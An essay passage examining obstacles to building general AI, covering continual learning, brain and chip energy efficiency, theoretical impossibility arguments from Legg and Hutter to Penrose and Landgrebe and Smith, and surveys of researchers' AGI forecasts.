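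where the gradient gives the direction in which the error grows fastest and η sets the size of the step. Nothing in the formula refers to earlier examples. Suppose that recognising dogs requires a certain weight to be between 2 and 3, and recognising plants requires it to be above 2.8. A value of 2.9 would do for both, but training on plants alone might push the weight to 4. Mixing dogs back into the lessons prevents much of the forgetting, at the price of repeating old training whenever the model learns something new.

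Companies also have practical reasons to keep a model's weights fixed after training. They would have to keep testing the safety of a model that changed every day, and a malicious user might teach it something harmful. With fixed weights, a company can do one expensive training run and make any number of identical copies of the result.

Hendrycks and colleagues called long-term memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck for current AI systems. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar case in 2025 with the example of a saxophone teacher. Each pupil leaves after one mistake, and the teacher writes instructions for the next, who has never touched a saxophone. No instructions would be good enough, because playing takes practice. People are useful at work largely because they remember past mistakes and get better at small things that nobody wrote down.

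The best-documented progress of 2026 came from improving the notes that models keep, without changing their weights. Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness preserved its earlier reasoning, so saved text can replace learning for the length of a game. But a job lasts much longer, and someone who reads and hears 15,000 words each working day takes in nearly 4 million words a year, or about 5 million tokens. A model that can read a million tokens at once would have to leave out most of this and choose correctly what to keep.

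Changing the weights safely is still mostly a research subject. Srikanth Ramaswamy's group at Newcastle University has proposed copying the brain's slower chemical signals, which control when it adapts, and other researchers are studying how the brain forms new connections without erasing old memories. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) still lists lifelong learning as something brains do with far less energy than AI systems need.

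None of this suggests that continual learning is impossible for a machine. If notes become good enough, an AI system might do most jobs without continual learning.

### Brain and computer energy use

The brain runs on about 20 watts, so in 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years) it uses about 5,600 kilowatt-hours. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 million kilowatt-hours, about as much as 56,000 brains use in that time. Epoch AI multiplied 246 million hours of chip use by the 700 watts that each chip can draw, then added power for cooling and other equipment and adjusted for chips rarely running at their maximum.

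Grok 4 therefore used 500 lifetimes of computation but 56,000 lifetimes of energy. If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it performs about 110 times as many operations per joule as the computers did. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, the two are about equally efficient, and at 10¹⁷, the brain is about 11,000 times as efficient. We can measure the brain's power use quite well, but its energy efficiency is as uncertain as its computing speed.

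The Transmitter attributes the brain's efficiency mainly to how rarely its neurons fire and how much random error it tolerates in their signals. Neurons use most of their energy to send electrical pulses, and those in the cortex send only about one every ten seconds, whereas artificial networks keep far more of their units active. Digital chips also use energy to compute exactly. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers disagree about what to compare, since it is unclear whether the brain's training includes evolution or only one lifetime.

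A trained model can answer a short message with less energy than a human brain would use. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A human brain uses that much in less than two minutes, so a person who takes ten minutes to write the same answer uses more energy than the chatbot, even without counting the rest of the body. AI agents that work for hours use much more than a chatbot, and AI worldwide already draws tens of gigawatts, compared with about 160 gigawatts for all human brains together.

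Inefficient use of energy makes AI more expensive, but only modestly. At 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity used to train Grok 4 would have cost between $25 million and $62 million, a small part of the $490 million total. Most of the money goes on chips. The power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year, so energy could still limit how fast companies build larger models.

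But a machine can surpass a body without being efficient. Newcomen's engine turned less than 1 percent of the energy in its coal into useful work, while muscle converts about 20 percent of the energy in food. Mine owners bought the engine anyway because coal was cheap at the pithead. Similarly, a data centre that uses as much power as 55 million brains may be wasteful, but that doesn't affect whether it can think.

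Efficiency matters more when a machine has to carry its own energy supply, as it did for aircraft engines. A robot with a two-kilowatt-hour battery could run one of the chips used to train Grok 4 for less than three hours, even if it never moved. It could send its camera images to a data centre instead, but the reply may come too late to stop a wet glass slipping from its fingers.

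## Theoretical arguments that general intelligence is hard or impossible to build

More chips and data would not help much if nobody knew what to build, or if no machine could ever do what a mind does. Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have argued for both claims since the early days of AI. Some of their arguments explain quite well why AGI did not arrive when its pioneers expected. They are less convincing as evidence that AGI is impossible, because each argument that would rule it out depends on a premise nobody has established.

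### Intelligence has no unit

Forces add up, so two ropes that each pull a sledge forward with 100 newtons pull it with a combined 200. An engineer who needs twice the force therefore has a definite target. IQ scores only rank people against each other, and two people with an IQ of 100 do not make one person with an IQ of 200. Legg and Veness warned in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that without a more precise definition of intelligence, people trying to build generally intelligent machines would have no reliable way to measure progress.

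Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had already proposed one. They collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, and condensed them into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for this ability is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π is the agent, which could be a person, a dog or a program, and Υ is its score. Each μ is an environment, such as a maze or chess, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, which Legg and Hutter limit to 1. The sum Σ includes every environment within this limit that a computer could in principle simulate.

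K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a string of a trillion random digits almost certainly has high complexity. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.

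The environments have to be weighted because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations, the principle known as Occam's razor. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test.

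The formula distinguishes general ability from specialised skill. Deep Blue would score very low despite its skill at chess, because chess is only one of many environments. A crude program that recorded which actions had earned rewards and mostly repeated them would score higher.

But nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every string of digits. Suppose such a program existed and was 100,000 bits long. We could add a few instructions to go through all possible strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. The enlarged program would still be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program so short can print, so the original program cannot exist. People can look for shorter descriptions of an environment, but they generally can't prove that they have found the shortest.

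Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a measure that also counts a program's running time, which makes it computable. José Hernández-Orallo had used a measure like this to grade letter puzzles such as a, d, g, j, where the next letter is m. Such approximations still depend on disputable choices. K varies with the programming language, and a 20-bit difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter expect such differences to be small between reasonable languages. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on making good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the weights.

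In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, the psychologist Steven Pinker calls the concept of general intelligence meaningless when people apply it to AI. He accepts the general factor that psychologists extract from intelligence tests, but compares it to horsepower, a meaningful number that does not explain how cars move.

Horsepower, though, supports the other side, because it helped Watt's customers choose engines whether or not it explained anything. Engineers also improve things they can measure only roughly, such as the comfort of a seat, by comparing one version with the next. Even a precise quantity need not be additive, since mixing two buckets of water at 40 degrees does not make water at 80.

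AI developers have worked in the same way. They trained language models to predict the next word, which hardly anyone considers a definition of intelligence, and the models improved at many other tasks. The lack of a unit probably slowed research, and it explains much of the dispute over whether AGI has arrived, but it can't prevent anyone from building AGI. ARC-AGI-3 is a rough measure too, since Astra's score depended so much on the harness, but Astra clearly beat OpenAI's earlier model even on the less favourable harness.

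### Skills that people cannot put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in the 1950s and 1960s that people know more than they can tell. One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who begins to fall to the right steers to the right, and the resulting turn keeps the bicycle up. In a steady turn, the radius is

r = v² / (g tan θ)

where v is the speed, θ the angle of lean and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. Cyclists obey this rule without knowing it, and learning the formula would not help a child to ride.

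Such tacit knowledge is a serious problem if programmers have to spell out everything a machine does. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) traces this worry back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus developed the problem into an attack on AI, most famously in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He and his brother Stuart later described how learners begin with explicit rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, and stop using them as they become expert. If they were right, programmers who interview experts and write down their rules would mostly record what beginners do. In the 1980s, companies built many programs this way, which often failed on cases the rules did not cover. The Cyc project began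 in 1984 to write down common sense, and its staff wrote millions of statements without producing a machine that had it.

When a machine learns from examples, people have to demonstrate what they know, but they don't have to write it down as rules. Nobody can state a rule that separates photographs of cats from those of dogs, but people can label the photographs, and a network can learn from the labels. Native speakers can't list all the rules of their grammar, but language models learned to follow most of them from text.

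Tacit knowledge therefore explains a good part of the delay, especially in the decades when researchers relied on hand-written rules and computers were too slow for much learning. But this doesn't show that a machine can never have such knowledge. Engine makers never faced the problem, because a steam pump works without any knowledge of how a labourer lifts a bucket.

The remaining argument is partly about data. A machine has nothing to learn from when a skill leaves no trace in text, pictures or measurements. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, claim that practical intelligence, which works below the level of consciousness, is entirely out of reach because nobody could ever supply suitable training data. "Ever" is too strong, because gloves with sensors can record how hard a person grips, and a robot can make its own data by trying things. But such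 data is scarce at present, particularly for work with the hands.

A trained model's knowledge is also tacit. Its rules are spread across billions of weights, which its developers can't read as they would an ordinary program. Engineers can use an S–N curve to estimate when a steel part will break, but nobody has an equally good method for predicting which request a language model will misunderstand.

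Dreyfus's deeper objection was that people notice what matters in a situation because they have bodies, needs and a place in society. The Riemann proof is some evidence that a language model can acquire part of an expert's feel for what matters, since mathematicians choose promising approaches largely by intuition. But a mathematician steered that work, and the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had trouble judging which of their ideas were worth pursuing.

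### Deutsch's missing theory of creativity

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, argues that AGI is certainly possible because the laws of physics allow a universal computer to simulate any physical object, including a brain. But in his 2012 essay *Creative blocks*, he argued that nobody knew how to begin. A LessWrong discussion, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, quotes his claim that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. In a version of the essay on the Oxford Martin School's website (2012), he wrote that no one was better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been.

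Deutsch argues that programmers cannot specify creativity as they specify everything else a program does. Programmers normally start from a specification. For a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, they can list some inputs with the correct outputs and check that the program produces them. They cannot do this for a program that finds a new explanation of dark matter, because any explanation they could list in advance would no longer be new.

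He also denies that people get knowledge by generalising from what they have observed. For decades, every calendar he saw had a year beginning with 19, yet he was not surprised when the years began with 20, because he could explain how calendars work. The introduction to his later essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) summarises his view, taken from the philosopher Karl Popper, that scientific theories are bold guesses, which evidence tests but does not produce. Deutsch therefore thinks AGI needs a philosophical breakthrough, a theory of how minds create explanations. Gizmodo's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?* describes this as a call to listen to philosophers.

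The claim that there had been no progress was doubtful even then. One reader in the LessWrong discussion objected that statistical models, including some neural networks, had been an important advance. The breakthrough in image recognition came that autumn, and the methods behind it later led to language models.

### Engines before thermodynamics

The history of the steam engine suggests that inventors do not always have to wait for a theory. Newcomen built his engine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot did not publish the first general theory of heat engines until 1824. In its modern form, Carnot's result is that an engine can turn at most a fraction

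1 − T(cold)/T(hot)

of its heat into work, with both temperatures in kelvin. If steam at 373 kelvin condenses at about 323, the limit is 13 percent. Newcomen's engine managed less than 1 percent, so a theory of the maximum would have been little use to him. Carnot himself still thought of heat as a fluid that engines did not use up, which was wrong.

Newcomen had some theory to work from. Seventeenth-century experimenters had found that the atmosphere exerts pressure, and Denis Papin had used condensing steam to move a small piston in 1690. AI developers have a comparable amount of theory. They understand the mathematics of adjusting a network's weights to reduce errors, but not why the resulting networks are as capable as they are.

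Engine builders could also recognise success, which Deutsch argues AI researchers cannot do. They could see whether an engine brought water out of the mine, and they measured its duty, which was how much water it raised for each bushel of coal. Around 1770, John Smeaton changed one part at a time on a small test engine and used the results to build engines with a much higher duty. From 1811, mine owners in Cornwall published monthly figures for their engines, and the average duty roughly tripled over the next 30 years. Engineers made most of these improvements without help from Carnot's theory.

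Creativity may have a measure comparable to duty, the work a steam engine does per unit of coal. Deutsch is right that nobody can write down a new explanation before somebody thinks of it, but people can often recognise a good one afterwards. Physicists could test a new explanation of dark matter by its predictions. Similarly, nobody could have specified the Riemann proof in advance, but several programs checked it once it existed. A developer can therefore reward a model for finding answers the developer does not know.

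The analogy with engines works less well when recognising success also requires creativity. Riemann supplied the statement that Claude helped to prove, and no program can check whether a question is worth asking or whether a proof explains anything. Deutsch could reasonably say that he meant these judgments. He also thinks an AGI must be free to make its own conjectures, but most AI models learn by pursuing goals their developers set.

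He believes AGI is possible, and his argument implies only a delay until somebody has the right idea. The breadth of what language models have learned since 2012 makes that prediction look less likely than it did. Guerzhoy expects theory to follow practice again. He thinks that if anyone ever demonstrates a system with human-level language, they will do so before anyone proves that it is human-level, or even that such a system is possible.

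### Lighthill's combinatorial explosion

Even a good theory would be useless if the calculations took too long. In a 1973 report on AI to Britain's Science Research Council, the mathematician James Lighthill blamed much of the field's disappointing record on what he called the combinatorial explosion. A program that chooses between 10 actions at each step has a million possible plans of 6 steps, but 10²⁰ plans of 20 steps. Methods that solved small puzzles therefore failed on realistic problems. Faster computers help little, because a machine 1,000 times as fast can search only three steps further ahead. The British government cut most of its support for AI research after the report.

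Lighthill accepted that programs could do better when people built in knowledge of the particular problem, but he did not expect this to produce general intelligence. Later programs learned such knowledge for themselves. A Go player has about 250 possible moves at each turn, which gives about 10²⁴ sequences of ten moves. If a trained network reliably picks the five most promising moves each time, only about 10 million sequences remain. Combinatorial explosion was a good explanation for the failures of the 1960s, and it still stops any program that searches without such knowledge.

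### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

A modern version of the argument claims to be a mathematical proof. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by training it on human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. From these examples, Ingenia must find an algorithm A, no longer than a set limit, that satisfies

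Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of those that people might display in situation s, and n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. For example, if two out of eight behaviours are human-like, random guessing succeeds 25 percent of the time. The algorithm has to do better than random guessing by ε(n), which can be tiny but must not shrink too quickly as n grows.

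Van Rooij and colleagues give Ingenia, their hypothetical engineer, much better conditions than a real engineer would have. The examples contain no errors, and Ingenia can sample them randomly and without bias. Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues also assume that human thought is a kind of computation, which guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists. Ingenia needs only a non-negligible chance of finding it.

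They conclude that the task is still intractable, meaning that no method can do it in a time that grows only as a power of n. For n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take a computer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second 40,000 years.

The proof relies on a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver is given a source of examples, each labeled 0 or 1, and a guarantee that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, given standard assumptions about which problems computers can solve quickly.

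Suppose Ingenia had a fast method of learning. We could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treat the labels as behaviours, and test the resulting algorithm on fresh examples. If it beat guessing, a perfect program would have to exist, and if it kept failing over many attempts, almost certainly no perfect program would exist. Ingenia's method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so the method cannot exist.

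Van Rooij and colleagues claim that nobody can produce AGI by machine learning in a realistic time, though they do not say it is impossible in principle. They call existing systems "decoys" that will be wrong in an enormous number of situations. They add that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because a fast way to make and combine the pieces would also be a fast way to make the whole.

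### Structure in behaviour and in learning systems

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. They describe the training examples as human behaviour, but their proof requires a method that can learn from almost any source of examples a computer can generate efficiently. Some of these sources are impossible to learn from, such as one that scrambles every input with a secure code, but nobody has shown that human behaviour is one of them.

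Guerzhoy points out that we could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels of photographs in the ImageNet collection" without changing the mathematics. The proof would then show that computers cannot learn to label those photographs, but they learned to do this in 2012. It would also show that they cannot learn to tell bright images from dark ones, although this only requires averaging each image's brightness.

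Human behaviour has much structure that a learner can use. Chess players make legal moves, and people mostly speak in grammatical sentences. Learning systems also have inductive biases, built-in tendencies to find some patterns more easily than others. A convolutional network, for example, looks for the same small shapes in every part of an image, which suits photographs because an eye looks much the same wherever it appears. No learner is good at every kind of problem, but a machine with general intelligence would only need to be good at the kinds people face.

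Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the difficulty, because a real engineer has worse data than Ingenia. Guerzhoy replies that they made Ingenia's task easier in some ways but possibly harder in another, by requiring a method that works on sources unrelated to people.

If a person encrypts a message with a secret key, no learner could predict the result without the key. Another person couldn't predict it either, so this failure would not make a machine less intelligent than a human. A better proof that some human behaviour is unlearnable would need an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. Guerzhoy argues only that whether machines can learn human behaviour is still an open question, and does not claim to have proved that they can.

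In his 2026 paper, he adds an argument from evolution. If producing creatures with human language is intractable for any physical process, either an extraordinarily unlikely event happened on Earth or the standard assumptions about intractable problems are false. This argument counts against broad claims that nothing could produce such creatures in a reasonable time. It is weaker against van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution did not learn from a collection of human behaviour.

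Van Rooij and Olivia Guest repeated the conclusion in a 2026 article for psychologists. Radboud University, where van Rooij works, quotes her warning that researchers cannot rely on AI "as if it's a cheat code".

Language models are hard to reconcile with the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. A model that picked at random from 130,000 possible tokens would match a person's next token roughly once in 130,000 attempts, and real models do far better. If the proof applied to written language, models would already have passed the very low standard it sets. Van Rooij and colleagues can answer that the theorem concerns what happens as situations get more complex, and that careful tests reveal errors people wouldn't make. But the theorem doesn't give a level of complexity at which learning must fail, so it can't explain why current models lack a particular ability, such as long-term memory.

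### Gödel's theorem

The physicist and mathematician Roger Penrose argues that no ordinary computer could match human understanding, however long it ran. He starts from a theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can apply. Kurt Gödel, who published the theorem in 1931, showed that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic has a true statement it cannot prove. The statement, G, amounts to "this system cannot prove G".

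Penrose argues that human understanding is not a computation that an ordinary computer can perform. If a program could produce every mathematical truth that people can recognise, it would amount to a formal system. Mathematicians who understood that system, he argues, could see that its Gödel sentence was true, although the system could not prove it. They would then recognise a truth that the program could not produce, which contradicts the initial assumption. He suggests that human understanding depends on undiscovered physics in the brain.

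The usual reply is that mathematicians know only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this too. To know that G is true, they would also have to know that F is consistent, and it is hard to see how they could know this about a program that captured all their own reasoning. Mathematicians make mistakes, even in the foundations of mathematics. Gottlob Frege published a system of logic in 1893 that he believed was sound, and Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it nine years later.

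If people are willing to assume that F is consistent anyway, a programmer can add that assumption to the computer's system as an axiom, and the enlarged system can then prove G. The enlarged system will have an unprovable statement of its own, but so would a person whose reasoning followed fixed rules. Turing made a similar point in 1950, observing that nobody had proved that human minds are free of the limits that apply to machines.

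If Penrose were right, no digital computer could have every human ability. But his argument would not explain the delay, because Gödel's theorem has nothing to do with why robots have difficulty folding towels or why language models fail to retain corrections. The Riemann proof does not refute Penrose, because Claude wrote it in Lean, a formal system, and he never denied that computers can find proofs inside one. The proof does make it harder to identify ordinary mathematical work that needs the special insight he describes.

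### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith also think AGI is impossible, but they do not appeal to unknown physics. They are strict materialists who argue that computers can only run mathematical models and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a mind. They see a brain in its surroundings as a complex system that constantly exchanges energy with its environment, depends on context and keeps changing in ways that do not repeat.

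Landgrebe and Smith express this in terms of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a gambler's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. The average over many gamblers grows by 5 percent a round, so after 100 rounds it is about 130 times the original amount. A few very lucky winners account for this high average. A typical gambler ends up with about half a percent of the starting sum, because one good and one bad round together multiply the money by 0.9.

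Machine learning normally assumes that the situations in which a model is used come from the same distribution as its training examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this assumption never holds in a non-ergodic world, so success on past data cannot guarantee future success.

They make a related argument against Deutsch's claim that a computer could simulate a brain. Even if the laws of physics permit it, a programmer would have to know the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and everything around them, which nobody can measure. A perfect simulation would also reproduce only one possible course of events. This is convincing as an argument against copying a brain particle by particle.

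A machine can match a mind's performance without modelling the mind. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess without simulating him. Legg and Hutter judge intelligence in general by performance, and would count even an absurdly large table of prepared answers as intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments. Similarly, an autopilot can handle turbulence, a standard example of a complex system, without predicting each gust of wind. It measures how far the aeroplane has tilted and corrects the error.

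Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that human brains can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. Brains must do this without a complete model of the world, so lacking one can't be enough to rule out a machine. People also have no guarantee that their experience will apply tomorrow, so a machine without that guarantee isn't certain to fail.

Peters's gamble illustrates how much a simple rule can achieve without prediction. If the gambler stakes only a quarter of their money each round, their total is multiplied by 1.125 or 0.9, and they typically gain about 86 percent after 100 rounds. Landgrebe and Smith fairly warn that the example is much simpler than real complex systems. But it demonstrates that non-ergodicity alone does not prevent good decisions, so they would need to show that something else about minds does.

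Landgrebe and Smith also criticise the evidence that machines are becoming general. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, after examining 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently and finding serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions, which would lower models' scores, but models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which would raise them. When a newer version that included private code was released, leading models scored about 23 percent on it, compared with more than 70 percent on the old test. They acknowledge that the new tasks were also harder, and that a flawed benchmark does not prove that an ability is missing.

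Landgrebe and Smith propose testing models on material that developers constantly renew and keep out of training, and predict that machines will fail because they cannot cope with sequences they have not seen. Some recent results count against this prediction. Astra learned unfamiliar games on ARC-AGI-3, and six weeks after the date on Landgrebe and Smith's paper, Claude helped write a proof that could not have been in its training data. However, the rules of those games and of the proof language Lean stay fixed while the model works. A year in one job, with changing customers, colleagues and regulations, would be closer to the conditions Landgrebe and Smith have in mind.

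## Surveys of researchers and the record of past forecasts

Few specialists agree with Penrose or with Landgrebe and Smith that AGI is impossible. When the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026, only four (3.9 percent) said nobody could ever build it, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Many researchers think present methods lack something important, and their estimates of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. Surveys are useful for learning what the field believes, but they deserve much less weight as a guide to dates, because a change of wording can move the answer by half a century and past forecasts have been badly wrong in both directions.

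### The AAAI question about scaling

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, published a report on the future of AI research. The panel of 24 experienced researchers who wrote it, including Rodney Brooks, also surveyed the society's wider community and received 475 responses. Of the respondents, 67 percent were mainly academic and 19 percent worked in corporate research (AAAI, 2025). About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. The report's introduction does not give the number of people invited.

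The survey's best-known question was whether "scaling up current AI approaches", mainly by building larger models and training them on more data, would produce AGI. Of those who answered, 76 percent thought this "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Fortune (2025) contrasted the result with the views of company leaders such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had said AGI could come as early as 2026. The magazine noted that such predictions help justify enormous spending on computers.

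The 76 percent probably does not describe all 475 people, because respondents could choose which of the report's 17 topics to answer questions on. Just over 55 percent, or about 260 people, chose reasoning, and 31 percent, or about 150, chose AI with a physical body. People with strong opinions about AGI may have been more likely to choose the AGI questions.

The question was about method, not time, so someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI within five years through a new idea. It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. Since early 2025, developers have relied much more on rewarding models for solving problems whose answers can be checked, and on better harnesses. So even if everyone agreed that a 2026 model was AGI, the doubters could still argue that scaling alone had not produced it.

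Other answers suggest what respondents thought was missing. Among those who chose reasoning, 61.8 percent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning they apply explicit rules, as a logic program does. Francesca Rossi, who led the study, takes a similar view. She told Brodsky in *Beyond big models* that models could solve Olympiad mathematics problems and still fail at arithmetic a schoolchild could do. She works at IBM, which has been developing systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules.

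The Riemann proof does not settle this disagreement, because a neural network wrote it and a symbolic program checked it. Rossi's side could argue that the checker made the result possible, while the other side could argue that it only verified the network's work.

Of the respondents who chose physical AI, 75 percent agreed that having a body matters for the future of AI research. The panel's chapter on the subject argues, much as Brooks does, that passively watching video does not teach a machine how to act. But it finds no intrinsic obstacle so far to building robots with human-level abilities. Only 35 percent of these respondents thought artificial evolution was a promising way to build such robots.

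### Researchers' views in October 2026

Cybernews asked its 103 researchers a similar question after the release of GPT-6 Astra. It defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. By this definition, 22.3 percent said AGI already existed. 52.4 percent thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. Another 19.4 percent thought current methods were enough, and 26.2 percent thought they might be.

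Doubts about current methods may have fallen in the 18 months between the two surveys, but the figures of 76 and 52 percent are hard to compare because the questions and samples were different. The second survey also had only 103 respondents, which gives its figure a sampling error of about ten percentage points either way. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* treats claims that AGI already exists as a sign that researchers still disagree about its definition.

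Some respondents to the Cybernews survey also thought AGI needed a breakthrough but did not expect a long wait. According to Playtech, 24.3 percent expected AGI within two years and 19.4 percent in three to five. Together with those who thought it had already arrived, they made up 68 of the 103 respondents. On another question, 54 said a breakthrough was necessary, so at least 19 people must have been in both groups. The survey closed six weeks before the Riemann proof appeared, so it may already understate researchers' confidence.

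### Every task or every occupation

The longest series of comparable forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed researchers four times since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all the questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022. The group asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people and, separately, when they will be able to take over every occupation. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50 percent chance.

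| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 people remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less at such venues.

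The two columns are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but in the latest survey it is 56 years later. AI Impacts doesn't know why the difference is so large. People may think of a whole job as including trust and responsibility, but forget these when they think of separate tasks. AI Impacts also asks first about particular occupations, including one that the respondent expects to be among the last to be automated, which may bring the hardest cases to mind.

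Respondents' answers also imply later dates when they estimate the probability of success by a given year than when they name the year at which the probability reaches a given level, though the two questions are logically equivalent.

The forecast date also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Suppose three people put the chance of success by 2040 at 10, 20 and 90 percent. The mean is 40 percent but the median is 20, so an analyst who uses medians may report a much later date from the same answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalysed the 2023 survey, using medians and combining the questions about tasks and occupations. The date at which the forecast reached a 50 percent chance moved from 2047 to 2073. Newspapers had mostly reported the earlier date, which came only from the question about tasks.

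The dates for every task have moved earlier in each round. A forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next year should move it now, so repeated changes in one direction can be a sign that forecasters are reacting too slowly to the evidence. But if each of the three changes were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. Most of the movement came between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so one large surprise could explain it.

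*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes an older survey, conducted in 2012 and 2013. Respondents gave a one-in-two chance that, by about 2040 to 2050, machines could do most human professions as well as a typical person. This is an easier standard than doing every task better and more cheaply.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with "superforecasters", who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. Its April and May 2026 survey defined AGI more narrowly than AI Impacts' questions did. The definition requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, and to cost no more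 than five times as much as that professional.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date is 2047.

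People often quote 2050 without the condition. On these figures, the overall chance is half of 80 percent, or about 40 percent, by 2050 and about 60 percent by 2065. It would pass 50 percent in the late 2050s. These estimates are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers.

A machine could meet the institute's definition without being able to lay a brick, whereas AI Impacts' question about every task includes bricklaying. The institute's date should therefore be earlier, but it is eight years later even before the adjustment. The panel is different from AI Impacts' sample, and its members have to predict when they will agree that AGI exists, as well as what machines will do. Agreement might take several more years among people who have argued about the meaning of AGI for decades.

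Answers to questions of this kind are easy to misreport. In a 2025 survey, the institute asked experts what share of its panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid progress" scenario best matched reality. The average expert said 23 percent. The institute first reported this as the scenario's probability, then corrected the report after readers objected.

### Laundry, running and mathematics

AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, also asked researchers when machines would master particular tasks. The median respondent expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, and a two-legged robot to beat the fastest people in a five-kilometre race through city streets by about 2028. The median respondent did not expect a machine to match the best students in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics examination for undergraduates, until about 2050, or to do publishable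 mathematical research on its own until about 2060.

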